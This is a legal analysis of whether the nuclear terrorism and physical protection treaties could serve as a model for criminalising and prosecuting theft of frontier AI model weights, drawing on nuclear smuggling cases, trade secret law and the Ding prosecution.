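The International Court of Justice (2012) accepted that a state may choose how to run its inquiry, but held that it may not delay it. Senegal should have begun establishing the facts by 2000 at the latest and asked Chad for help. A hearing at which a judge confirmed Habré's identity and read him the allegations did not count as an inquiry. Passing the right laws was not enough either, because a state must also use them. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012),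 Senegal had to submit the case for prosecution "without further delay" if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint.

The Court confirmed that even promptly submitting a case to prosecutors does not guarantee a trial. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires prosecutors to decide as they would for any other grave crime under their own law. They therefore cannot treat the case less seriously because it is diplomatically inconvenient, but a foreign government cannot insist on charges. A conviction is even less certain, particularly when the witnesses and documents are in another country.

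The duty to extradite or prosecute also does not guarantee that a state will surrender its own nationals. Many states refuse to, and some are legally allowed to do so only if the person returns home to serve the sentence. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention accepts that arrangement as full compliance if both states agree to it. Otherwise, a state that keeps its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors. This compromise works only if those prosecutors are independent, and it offers little when the suspect's government protects him.

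The International Court of Justice also held that Senegal's duty covered only torture committed after 26 June 1987, when the convention took effect for it, although Senegal was free to prosecute earlier acts. A treaty on AI weights would presumably likewise not oblige a state to prosecute thefts committed before that state joined. This would be so even if the thief were still running the model, unless the treaty made possessing or using a stolen copy a separate offence.

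Belgium could take Senegal to court because both had accepted a clause that allowed a suit once negotiation and an attempt at arbitration had failed. Both nuclear treaties have similar clauses, but a state may opt out of them when it joins. A state that opts out must still extradite or prosecute, but other parties may have no court in which to enforce that duty.

### Four states and one copied file

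Suppose an AI developer has its office and servers in state B. One of its employees, a national of state A, copies a frontier model's weights from those servers to his cloud account in state C, then flies to state D. All four states have joined a treaty that makes the theft of weights a crime and adopts the jurisdiction rules of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

B has the clearest claim, because the employee and the server were both there when he copied the file. If he had worked from home in A, he would have acted in A on a machine in B. The nuclear treaties have no rule for that, because someone who takes plutonium normally has to be where the plutonium is. Courts in many countries treat a crime as committed on their territory if any part of it happened there, so A and B could probably both claim jurisdiction.

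C's territorial claim is harder to settle because it depends on whether the crime was over once the copy left the developer's control. If it was, C is only where the copy is stored. If the crime includes obtaining a usable copy, part of it took place in C. The smuggling offence in the Amended Physical Protection Convention suggests a simpler solution, which is to make sending weights across a border without authority a crime in itself. Both B and C would then have territorial jurisdiction, and no court would have to decide where the theft ended.

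A cloud account may not have a single location, however. The provider may split the file between data centres or keep backups in two more countries without telling the customer. If storing a copy is enough, those countries also gain jurisdiction over a theft they know nothing about. Overlapping claims are normal under the nuclear treaties, but D would have to notify every state with jurisdiction and might be unable to identify them all. Jurisdiction would be easier to apply if it were based on where the thief acted, which server he copied from and where he chose to send the file.

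A must have jurisdiction because the employee is its national. It could ask D for him, or try him if he came home.

D has no link to the theft except his arrival, so its duties would unfold as follows:

1. B informs D that the suspect has landed, and D investigates the report.
2. D detains him if the circumstances warrant it, allows him to contact A's consulate, and notifies A, B and any other state that it knows to have jurisdiction.
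3. A and B each request extradition. D may choose either, or refuse both.
4. If D refuses both, it submits the case to its own prosecutors. They will need server logs from B and account records from C.

The last step could fail even if everyone acts in good faith. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires parties to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" with evidence, but also lets them withhold information that would endanger their security. B might be reluctant to show D's courts how its most valuable model was stored and guarded. D would then have a suspect and a duty to consider prosecution, but perhaps not enough evidence to charge him.

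Extraditing the employee would also leave the copy in C. Article 22 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not let a state exercise powers reserved for the local authorities in another state's territory, so B would need C's help to seize the account. If the employee had already downloaded the file in D, D would also have a copy to find.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the closest existing model for crimes that involve data. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) notes that the convention remains untested more than a year after states signed it in Hanoi. Its Article 22 requires less of states than the nuclear treaties do (text published by the Council of the European Union). The table assumes that one of the convention's offences covers what the employee did.

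| State | Link to the theft | Under the nuclear treaties' rules | Under Article 22 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The suspect is its national | Must have jurisdiction | May have jurisdiction |
| B | He acted there, on a server there | Must have jurisdiction | Must have jurisdiction |
| C | The copy arrived there | Must have jurisdiction, if the offence took place partly in C | The same |
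| D | He is there now | Must have jurisdiction if it does not extradite him | May have jurisdiction if it does not extradite him |

Like the nuclear treaties, Article 22 refers to an offence committed "in the territory" of a state, but it has no test for where a copy is when the file passes through several states. States that learn of parallel investigations must consult one another, as appropriate, which might at least stop A and B from working against each other.

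The conventions differ most in what they require of D. Under the cybercrime convention, a state must submit a case to its prosecutors only if it refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its own national, and only if the requesting state asks it to. The employee is not D's national, so D could refuse to extradite him on some other lawful ground, decline to prosecute, and let him go without violating the convention. If he had flown home to A, and A had refused to extradite him solely because of his nationality, A would have had to submit the case to its prosecutors at B's request. A thief could therefore be safer in a third country than at home. The nuclear treaties close that gap, and a treaty on weights would need to do the same.

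The cybercrime convention also does not bar the political offence exception. An employee who said he took the weights to expose a dangerous project could therefore raise the exception if D's law or its extradition treaty with B still allowed it.

### If D has no matching crime

D might also refuse to extradite under the dual criminality rule, which requires the act to be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. The nuclear treaties don't mention this rule, but they make extradition subject to the conditions in the requested state's law, which commonly include it. In practice, the rule is met because the treaties require every party to criminalize the same acts.

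Article 37 of the cybercrime convention explicitly requires that the conduct be punishable in both states. Under Article 35, the two states need not use the same name or category for the crime, so the requirement is met if B charges the employee with theft of trade secrets and D treats the same conduct as computer misuse. A state whose law permits it may even extradite for conduct that it doesn't punish itself. But D may also make extradition conditional on a minimum penalty, so an offence that carries only a fine there might not qualify.

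If D never joined the treaty on weights, extradition would depend on its ordinary law. Suppose D defines theft as taking a thing away from its owner, and hacking as breaking into a computer. The employee left the original on the server and logged in with his own password. Unless D has another offence that covers the conduct, such as one on trade secrets, its courts would find no equivalent to B's charge and would have to release him, even if D's government wanted to extradite him.

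Joining the treaty would not solve this by itself. D might ratify it but delay the legislation, as Senegal did. D would then be in breach of the treaty, but its courts could still find that the act was not a crime in D when the employee committed it. D might also criminalize "stealing" weights but leave its judges to apply their usual definition of theft. That definition covers taking plutonium but might not cover copying a file, so the treaty would have to state that unauthorized copying is enough.

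D could not easily fix the omission after an arrest, because criminal law does not normally apply to acts committed before it existed. Senegal amended its constitution in 2008 so that this principle would not prevent trials for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, if the acts were already crimes under international law at the time. Copying a file of weights is not a crime of that kind, so D would need its offence in force before the employee copied the file.

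## Have the conventions worked?

The two treaties have had a more visible effect on national laws than on the number of trials. Most states have joined them, and prosecutors in the United States have charged people with smuggling nuclear material, which Congress made an offence because of the 2005 Amendment. But there appears to be no public record of an extradition under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, and nobody knows how many thefts either treaty has deterred.

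### Who has joined and who has not

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 127 parties to the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. It lists 138 parties to the *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, including Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. The table compares these figures with NTI's count of 164 parties to the original physical protection convention, and with the party totals for three other suppression conventions in the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

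| Treaty | Adopted | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing convention | 1999 | 191 |
| Hostages convention | 1979 | 176 |
| Terrorist bombings convention | 1997 | 170 |
| Original physical protection convention | 1979 | 164 |
| Amended Physical Protection Convention | 2005 | 138 |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | 2005 | 127 |

Age explains only part of the difference. The financing convention is six years older than the Nuclear Terrorism Convention but has 64 more parties. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council called on every state to join the financing convention, which probably raised its membership more than the extra years did.

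Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. So are Egypt, Iran and Myanmar. More surprisingly, Greece and Bulgaria, which runs a nuclear power station, were among 28 states that had signed the convention without ratifying it, according to the list that NTI stopped updating in April 2026.

More of this group has joined the Amended Physical Protection Convention. Israel, Myanmar and Pakistan are all parties, and North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state that is not. Egypt and Iran have not joined either. One possible reason for the higher participation is that the amended convention does not cover military material, while the Nuclear Terrorism Convention does.

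These gaps matter because only parties have a duty to extradite or prosecute. If a plutonium thief flees to Iran, Iran has no such duty under either treaty. Pakistan would have one under the Amended Physical Protection Convention, but it has made no treaty commitment to pursue someone who plotted to kill a person with hospital caesium. About 26 parties to the original physical protection convention have not accepted the Amendment. They must still punish theft, but they have no treaty duty to punish smuggling, and they can still refuse extradition on the ground that the offence was political.

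### Why the Amendment took almost eleven years

The Amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties to the original convention, which by 2016 meant 102 of 152. Nicaragua became the 102nd on 8 April 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016), and the Amendment entered into force a month later. The required number had risen since 2005 because it grew by two for every three states that joined the original convention.

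Most of the delay in bringing the CPPNM Amendment into force seems to have come from low priority, not opposition. Schneidmiller (2016) reported in *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force* that the amendment needed eleven more ratifications on 22 February 2016. Those eleven came in less than seven weeks, although the first 91 had taken more than ten years. During those weeks, world leaders met in Washington for a Nuclear Security Summit. A summit document listed recent ratifications by eight states, including Cameroon, Kuwait and Pakistan, according to The NEWS's *Nuclear materials* (2016). The summit apparently prompted ratifications that a decade of reminders had not, because governments wanted something to announce by then.

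Some states also needed practical help. Canada had spent $720,000 since 2011 on six regional workshops and follow-up assistance, and Nigeria hosted a workshop for African governments in 2012, according to the IAEA's *New Nuclear Security Agreement will Reduce Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*.

The United States was slow for a different reason. The Senate consented to both treaties in September 2008, but American practice is to change the law before ratifying, and Congress did not pass the necessary legislation until 2 June 2015. It made only modest changes to the existing law on nuclear material, adding one new offence, some wider grounds of jurisdiction, an exclusion for military forces and a few definitions, so drafting alone can't explain the delay of nearly seven years.

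### What the duties look like in national law

That law is section 831 of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress first passed in 1982 to implement the original physical protection convention. Govinfo's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials* reproduces the current text and its history. The text closely follows the treaty's list of crimes but goes beyond it in several places.

Section 831 covers thefts that both treaties miss. It applies to military as well as civilian material, so a technician who takes 5 grams of plutonium from an American weapons laboratory to sell commits a crime. Since 1996 it has also covered "nuclear byproduct material", which means anything containing a radioactive isotope that a reactor or accelerator has created. This includes caesium sources, so someone who steals one from a hospital for its scrap value is guilty too.

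Congress also settled whether a person who handles nuclear material dangerously must know about the danger, which the treaty leaves open. The 1982 version required that knowledge. In 1996 Congress replaced it with a test that is met if dangerous circumstances exist or "have been represented to the defendant to exist". The second half of the test helps undercover officers, because a suspect can be guilty even if the officer invented the danger.

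The offence Congress added in 2015 implements the Amendment's clause on smuggling. It punishes anyone who intentionally moves nuclear material into or out of any country without lawful authority. American courts can try a foreigner for it even if he did everything abroad, provided he is later found in the United States. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, or 10 for conspiracy. The same statute created section 2332i, which makes the crimes in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention offences under American law.

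Two states can implement the same article of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and still have different crimes. Britain implemented the convention through sections 9 to 11 of its Terrorism Act 2006, which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The possession offence in section 9 applies only to someone who intends the material for terrorism, which British law defines partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The convention doesn't require such a cause. A laboratory worker who keeps a radioactive source to poison a romantic rival would therefore commit the convention's offence but not the one in section 9, and British prosecutors would have to charge him with something else.

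### Prosecutions

The best-documented case involves Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese man whom American prosecutors describe as a leader of the yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates. From 2019 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) investigated him for trafficking drugs and weapons. He told an undercover agent that he also had nuclear material from Myanmar to sell. According to the US Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty To Nuclear Materials Trafficking*, the agent introduced him to a supposed buyer, a colleague posing as an Iranian general. Ebisawa offered the "general" plutonium, which he said would be "better" than uranium for a weapons programme. The seller was to be the leader of an insurgent group in Myanmar, who wanted the money to buy weapons.

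In February 2022, one of Ebisawa's associates showed the agent two plastic containers of yellow powder in a hotel room in Thailand. Thai authorities seized them, and an American laboratory found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in the powder. The department describes the quantities only as "detectable". Agents arrested Ebisawa in Manhattan in April 2022. He pleaded guilty to six counts in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in March 2026, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026).

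The treaty probably shaped the charges against Ebisawa. One count was for international trafficking of nuclear materials, with a maximum of 20 years, and another was for conspiracy to do so, with a maximum of 10. Those maximums match section 831, and the first count fits the smuggling offence of 2015. If prosecutors used that offence, Ebisawa pleaded guilty to a crime that entered American law because of the Amendment. The offence also suited a sting, because a smuggling charge doesn't depend on whether the buyer is real, unlike a charge of contributing to a group's crime under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

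The treaty's effect on the sentence is much less certain. Each of the two drug counts carried 10 years to life, so Ebisawa could have received the same 20 years even if he had never mentioned plutonium.

In the second American case, Jacob Miller of Massachusetts sold samples of chemical elements through his business, Collect The Periodic Table. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to importing nuclear material without lawful authority, among other crimes, after buying plutonium from Russia and selling it to customers in the United States and abroad. The US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026) gives his sentencing date as 21 January 2027. The case involved no weapons programme, real or invented, and nothing in the charges suggests that he wanted to hurt anyone with the plutonium, so the Nuclear Terrorism Convention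 would not have applied to him. The wording of the import charge again matches the offence of 2015. But the Atomic Energy Act already prohibited importing plutonium without a licence, so Miller would probably have been prosecuted even without the treaty.

Convictions under section 831 may be more common than these two cases suggest. TRAC's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, a page from a data project at Syracuse University, shows 12 convictions in fiscal year 2025. It doesn't name the cases, so the figure should be read with caution.

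Courts in Georgia and Moldova convicted uranium smugglers before the Amendment took effect anywhere. In 2010 a Georgian court sentenced two Armenians, Sumbat Tonoyan and Hrant Ohanyan, to 13 and 14 years for bringing about 18 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi by train. In 2011 Moldovan police broke up a group offering a few grams, and its middleman, Teodor Chetrus, got five years. No treaty then required states to criminalize nuclear smuggling. The original convention did require both countries to punish theft and dangerous handling, which may have influenced their laws, but these cases show that states will prosecute smugglers without the Amendment.

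None of these suspects had to be extradited. Khaosod English's *Feds Accuse Alleged Japanese Crime Boss of Conspiring to Traffic Nuclear Material* (2024) reports that the DEA arrested Ebisawa and three others in Manhattan in a sting. Miller lived in Massachusetts, and the police in Georgia and Moldova caught their suspects where they had come to sell. An undercover buyer can choose the meeting place, which often determines which court tries the case. This would work equally well against someone selling stolen AI weights, who also has to find a customer, but not against a thief who keeps the file.

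The duty to extradite or prosecute under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention remains largely untested. The best-known killing with radioactive material, the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, happened before the convention entered into force.

### What the incident figures show

The IAEA keeps an Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. They reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International gives the breakdown:

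| Likely connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 359 | 8% |
| Unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| No | 3,147 | 68% |

The largest group consists mostly of incidents caused by carelessness, such as throwing away a radioactive source with scrap metal. In 2024 states reported 147 incidents, and the IAEA (2025) classed only three as likely trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the increase to states reporting older incidents late.

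Thefts are regular, but they seldom involve material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The database contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts, mostly of radioactive sources used in industry and medicine. About 400 occurred during authorised transport, and in more than 59 per cent of those the material is still missing. Only about 4 per cent of all reported thefts had a confirmed link to trafficking, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). When investigators could establish a motive for trafficking, it was usually money.

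Incidents involving nuclear material have declined over the long term, even though the amount in peaceful use grew by 70 per cent between 1999 and 2016. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon have been of a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

The dates of the treaties don't fit this trend well. The last seizure of kilograms of material came 13 years before the Nuclear Terrorism Convention entered into force and 22 years before the Amendment did. The original physical protection convention entered into force in 1987, but the worst years came after that. Better guarding of former Soviet stockpiles, partly with American money, is at least as good an explanation as the treaties. The IAEA associates the trends with better detection, changes in reporting and international cooperation.

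The figures also depend heavily on who reports. One state's change of practice produced a notable rise in 2006 and 2007, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The IAEA does not know how many illicit sales have succeeded. The database leaves out smugglers who were never caught and people who decided against theft because they feared prison.

### Are the treaties more than symbolic?

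A sceptic can make a strong case from this record that the conventions have not worked. No known extradition has relied on the Nuclear Terrorism Convention in the two decades since its adoption. States catch smugglers with undercover officers and ordinary criminal law. Neither treaty empowers the IAEA or any other body to inspect a state's security or decide whether its laws are good enough. Several of the states that most worry nuclear experts have not joined.

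Defenders of the treaties reply that a law can be useful before anyone enforces it. Common definitions make one state's charges more likely to match another's. The duty to extradite or prosecute removes legal safe havens, and the treaties give police and prosecutors a basis for helping each other. In *ICYMI*, a post for Harvard's Belfer Center on the Amendment's entry into force, Roth adds that the amended convention could help states hold each other accountable because it requires a conference to review how it is working.

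The evidence for these benefits is strongest for legislation, since Congress passed both the 1982 law and the 2015 smuggling offence to carry out treaty obligations. Spain provides some evidence on security. It accepted the Amendment in 2007 and updated its rules for guarding nuclear sites in 2011 and 2015, before the treaty required it to, although it might have updated them anyway. The claim about common definitions is weaker, as Britain's terrorism requirement shows.

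The Ebisawa case is ambiguous evidence that the conventions help countries assist each other. Police in Denmark, Indonesia, Japan and Thailand helped the DEA, and all four countries belong to both nuclear treaties. But the DEA was running a drugs investigation, and the UN convention against drug trafficking, which has 192 parties, provides its own basis for cooperation. The published accounts do not mention anyone invoking a nuclear treaty. Myanmar has joined the Amended Physical Protection Convention but is not among the countries the DEA thanked. Its promise to control nuclear material could have little effect on a supply that an insurgent leader claimed to hold.

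There has been little time to see whether review conferences work. The Amendment's parties held their first from 28 March to 1 April 2022, according to Energy Jobline (2025), almost a year after the five-year mark. The second is due in April 2027, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has no review conference.

Deterrence is the benefit that matters most, but the available figures can't measure it. Few people try to sell plutonium. That may be because they fear prosecution in every country they could flee to, or because plutonium is well guarded, hard to handle and almost impossible to sell except to undercover police. Either explanation would account for the small number of cases. Comparing states that joined early with states that joined late might help in principle, but there are so few incidents, and reporting habits differ so much,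 that one country's decision to report more carefully could hide any effect of the treaty.

How often states use the treaties is a narrower question and should be easier to answer. A state that prosecutes someone for an offence under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention must report the outcome to the UN Secretary-General, and one that does so under the Amended Physical Protection Convention must report it to the IAEA. A public register of those outcomes that also recorded any extradition and its legal basis would show whether the duty to extradite or prosecute has ever decided a case.

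## What can existing law do about stolen AI weights?

Someone who copies a frontier model's weights from an American developer and sells them can already go to prison. Police and prosecutors have caught nuclear smugglers mainly by using undercover officers and ordinary criminal law, and ordinary law might be enough for weights too. A treaty would be worth negotiating only for the thefts and thieves that existing offences don't cover.

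### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

As of 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but the weights of less capable models have leaked. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small American company, reported a breach of its code repositories, and its image-generating models soon circulated online. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a message board, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Only the NovelAI case clearly involved a break-in. The Mistral leak came from someone who had permission to have the file, and the LLaMA leak probably did too.

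The lack of any known theft of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original on the server, so a developer may never notice the theft, and one that does may not disclose it. Attackers' tools are also improving. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks, including by groups associated with states.

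### When copying is not stealing

Courts in England and Canada have refused to treat confidential information as something that can be stolen. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an engineering student at Liverpool University got hold of an exam paper before the exam. He meant to return the paper after reading it, so prosecutors charged him with stealing the information on it. The English court held that he had not committed theft because confidential information is not property under the Theft Act 1968.

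The Supreme Court of Canada reached the same result in *R v Stewart* in 1988. A consultant, apparently working for a union that wanted to organise a Toronto hotel, offered a security guard money to copy the names and addresses of about 600 employees without removing the records. The court held that this would not have been theft, because confidential information was not property for this purpose and because the hotel would still have had it. The judges thought that if such information deserved protection, Parliament should provide it.

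Someone who copies weights and leaves the original in place is in the consultant's position. An American appeals court took a similar view of software as late as 2012, when it overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had uploaded trading software from Goldman Sachs before leaving for a competitor. The court held that intangible code was not "goods" under the federal law on stolen property, and that the trade secret statute did not apply because the bank used the software internally and had no plan to sell it. Later that year, Congress amended the trade secret statute to include products and services that a company uses in commerce but does not sell. The change matters for AI because developers run some of their strongest models only in-house.

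Other legislatures have also created new offences instead of broadening the definition of "theft". In 2020, Canada made it a crime to obtain a trade secret by fraudulent means, or to acquire or share one knowing that someone else had obtained it that way. Britain still has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. Its National Security Act 2023 punishes people who obtain one without authority, but only if their conduct is linked to a foreign power. Prosecutors would have to charge a thief with no such link under hacking or fraud law.

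### What American law covers

Most of the leading developers are American, so federal law would probably govern the first big case. It offers three main charges.

| Offence (Title 18, US Code) | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets, section 1832 | Taking, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorization | Intends someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer harm | 10 years |
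| Economic espionage, section 1831 | The same | Intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government or its agent or instrumentality | 15 years |
| Obtaining information by computer intrusion, section 1030(a)(2) | Getting information from a computer, or part of one, that the person has no permission to enter | Intentional access | Usually 1 year for a first offence, or 5 if the aim was financial gain or the information is worth more than $5,000 |

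A closed model's weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. They are technical information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Both trade secret statutes explicitly mention copying, downloading and uploading, so a court would not have to decide whether the developer had lost anything.

The statutes protect commercial value, though, which leaves gaps when the concern is danger. Suppose a member of an extremist group copies a model because he wants its help with a pathogen. Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone economically, and section 1831 covers theft for a foreign government, so the theft itself might fall under neither. Prosecutors could still charge him with hacking if he broke in, or with a terrorism or weapons offence if they could prove his plan. An activist who publishes the weights on principle could also argue that neither section applies, but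 he would be less likely to succeed because he must expect other companies to profit from the weights.

Criminal trade secret law also protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer with careless security could therefore lose this protection, even though its weights are the easiest to steal. Once a thief has published the weights and they have become generally known, people who download them later probably commit no trade secret offence.

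The hacking statute is limited in a different way, because it does not cover people who misuse access they already have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated section 1030, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose was irrelevant. An engineer with permission to open a file of weights would have the same defence if he copied it for a competitor.

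Export law may cover some of the remaining cases. In June 2026, the United States began to apply licence requirements to individual models. Anyone who knowingly sends the weights of one of these models abroad without a required licence could face up to 20 years in prison, whatever the motive. This is the closest American equivalent to the nuclear treaty's smuggling offence, but it applies only to models that the government has decided to control.

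### United States v. Ding

No court has yet applied these statutes to stolen weights. The nearest case is *United States v. Ding*, in which an engineer took documents about the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, but not the models themselves.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. He copied internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. By the government's count, he transferred 1,255 documents between spring 2022 and spring 2023. They described the processors Google designs for AI, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

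Around June 2022, the Google engineer also discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

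A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* of February 2025 sorted the documents into seven categories and, for each one, charged him with one count of theft under section 1832 and one of espionage under section 1831. It did not charge him with hacking. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused because section 1831 does not require a government's involvement.

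At trial in San Francisco, prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents whenever investors asked for technical details. Their experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

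The jurors also found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 trade secrets it alleged, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). They could still convict on every count, presumably because one proven secret in each category was enough.

In June, Chhabria refused to grant a new trial but postponed his decision on the espionage counts (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the seven theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google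 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

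On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a law against foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures". The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors can challenge this kind of acquittal because it came after a jury's verdict, which an appeals court could restore without a new trial. They would have to show that a reasonable jury could have convicted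 on the evidence (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

### Why the espionage counts failed

The prosecutors' main difficulty was timing. Ding had finished uploading the documents by the spring of 2023, but the best evidence of his interest in the Chinese government came from that autumn, when he applied for a state talent programme and hoped to work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this what Ding had intended in the spring.

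The prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria asked how the download could be part of the same crime if the theft was complete in April. He also said the prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed that with a few sentences at trial.

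In acquitting former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage, Judge Chhabria wrote that the evidence by late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The judge reasoned that Ding's colleagues in China had no known government affiliation, and that nothing showed he meant to hand the secrets to an official. But selling something to a government usually benefits it, so an appeals court could see the case differently.

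The case supports modelling a weights-theft offence on the nuclear theft clause, under which the thief's purpose is irrelevant. The charges that survived also had a mental element, but Ding's own pitches to investors did much to prove it. If the only available charge had required proof of help to a foreign state, he would have gone free. A treaty could still set a heavier penalty for stealing weights for a government or to build a weapon, as long as the basic offence doesn't require either purpose.

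As the dispute about December 2023 suggests, a thief may decide what to do with a file long after copying it. If keeping, using or passing on a stolen copy is a separate offence, prosecutors can rely on what he intended at that later time. Both American trade secret statutes already cover possession, and the indictment cited those clauses, but the prosecution built its case on the copying.

*Ding* is only one trial judge's ruling, and the appeals court may reverse it. The case was also not typical of espionage, because the defendant was working mainly for himself. Prosecutors with messages from an intelligence officer would have had much less trouble.

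### What the cybercrime conventions require

One treaty already obliges its parties to criminalize hacking, and another will do so once it is in force. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which states signed in Budapest in 2001, had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The UN Convention against Cybercrime needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Three offences that appear in both are relevant to weights:

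- **Illegal access** (Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, Article 7 of the UN convention) means entering any part of a computer system without right. An outsider who breaks into a developer's servers commits it before he copies anything. A state may narrow the offence, for example to cases where the intruder gets past a security measure.
- **Illegal interception** (Articles 3 and 8) means capturing a private transmission of data by technical means. It would apply to someone who copied weights as they travelled between two data centres.
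- **Data interference** (Articles 4 and 9) means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. A thief who only makes a copy leaves the weights as they were, so he would commit this offence only if he did something else as well, such as erasing the server's logs.

None of the three makes copying itself a crime. Article 13 of the UN convention, whose title refers to "theft or fraud" through a computer system, requires the offender to cause someone a loss of property by altering data, interfering with a system or deceiving a person. A developer whose weights have been copied still has them, so the same problem arises as in *R v Stewart*.

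The treaties are more useful for gathering evidence. A party to the Budapest Convention can ask another party to quickly preserve stored data related to any crime with electronic evidence, through contact points that operate around the clock. The UN convention has a similar network and also allows states to share evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. If an employee has copied a model to a cloud account abroad, investigators could ask the authorities there to preserve the account's contents before he deletes or moves them, even without evidence that he hacked anything.

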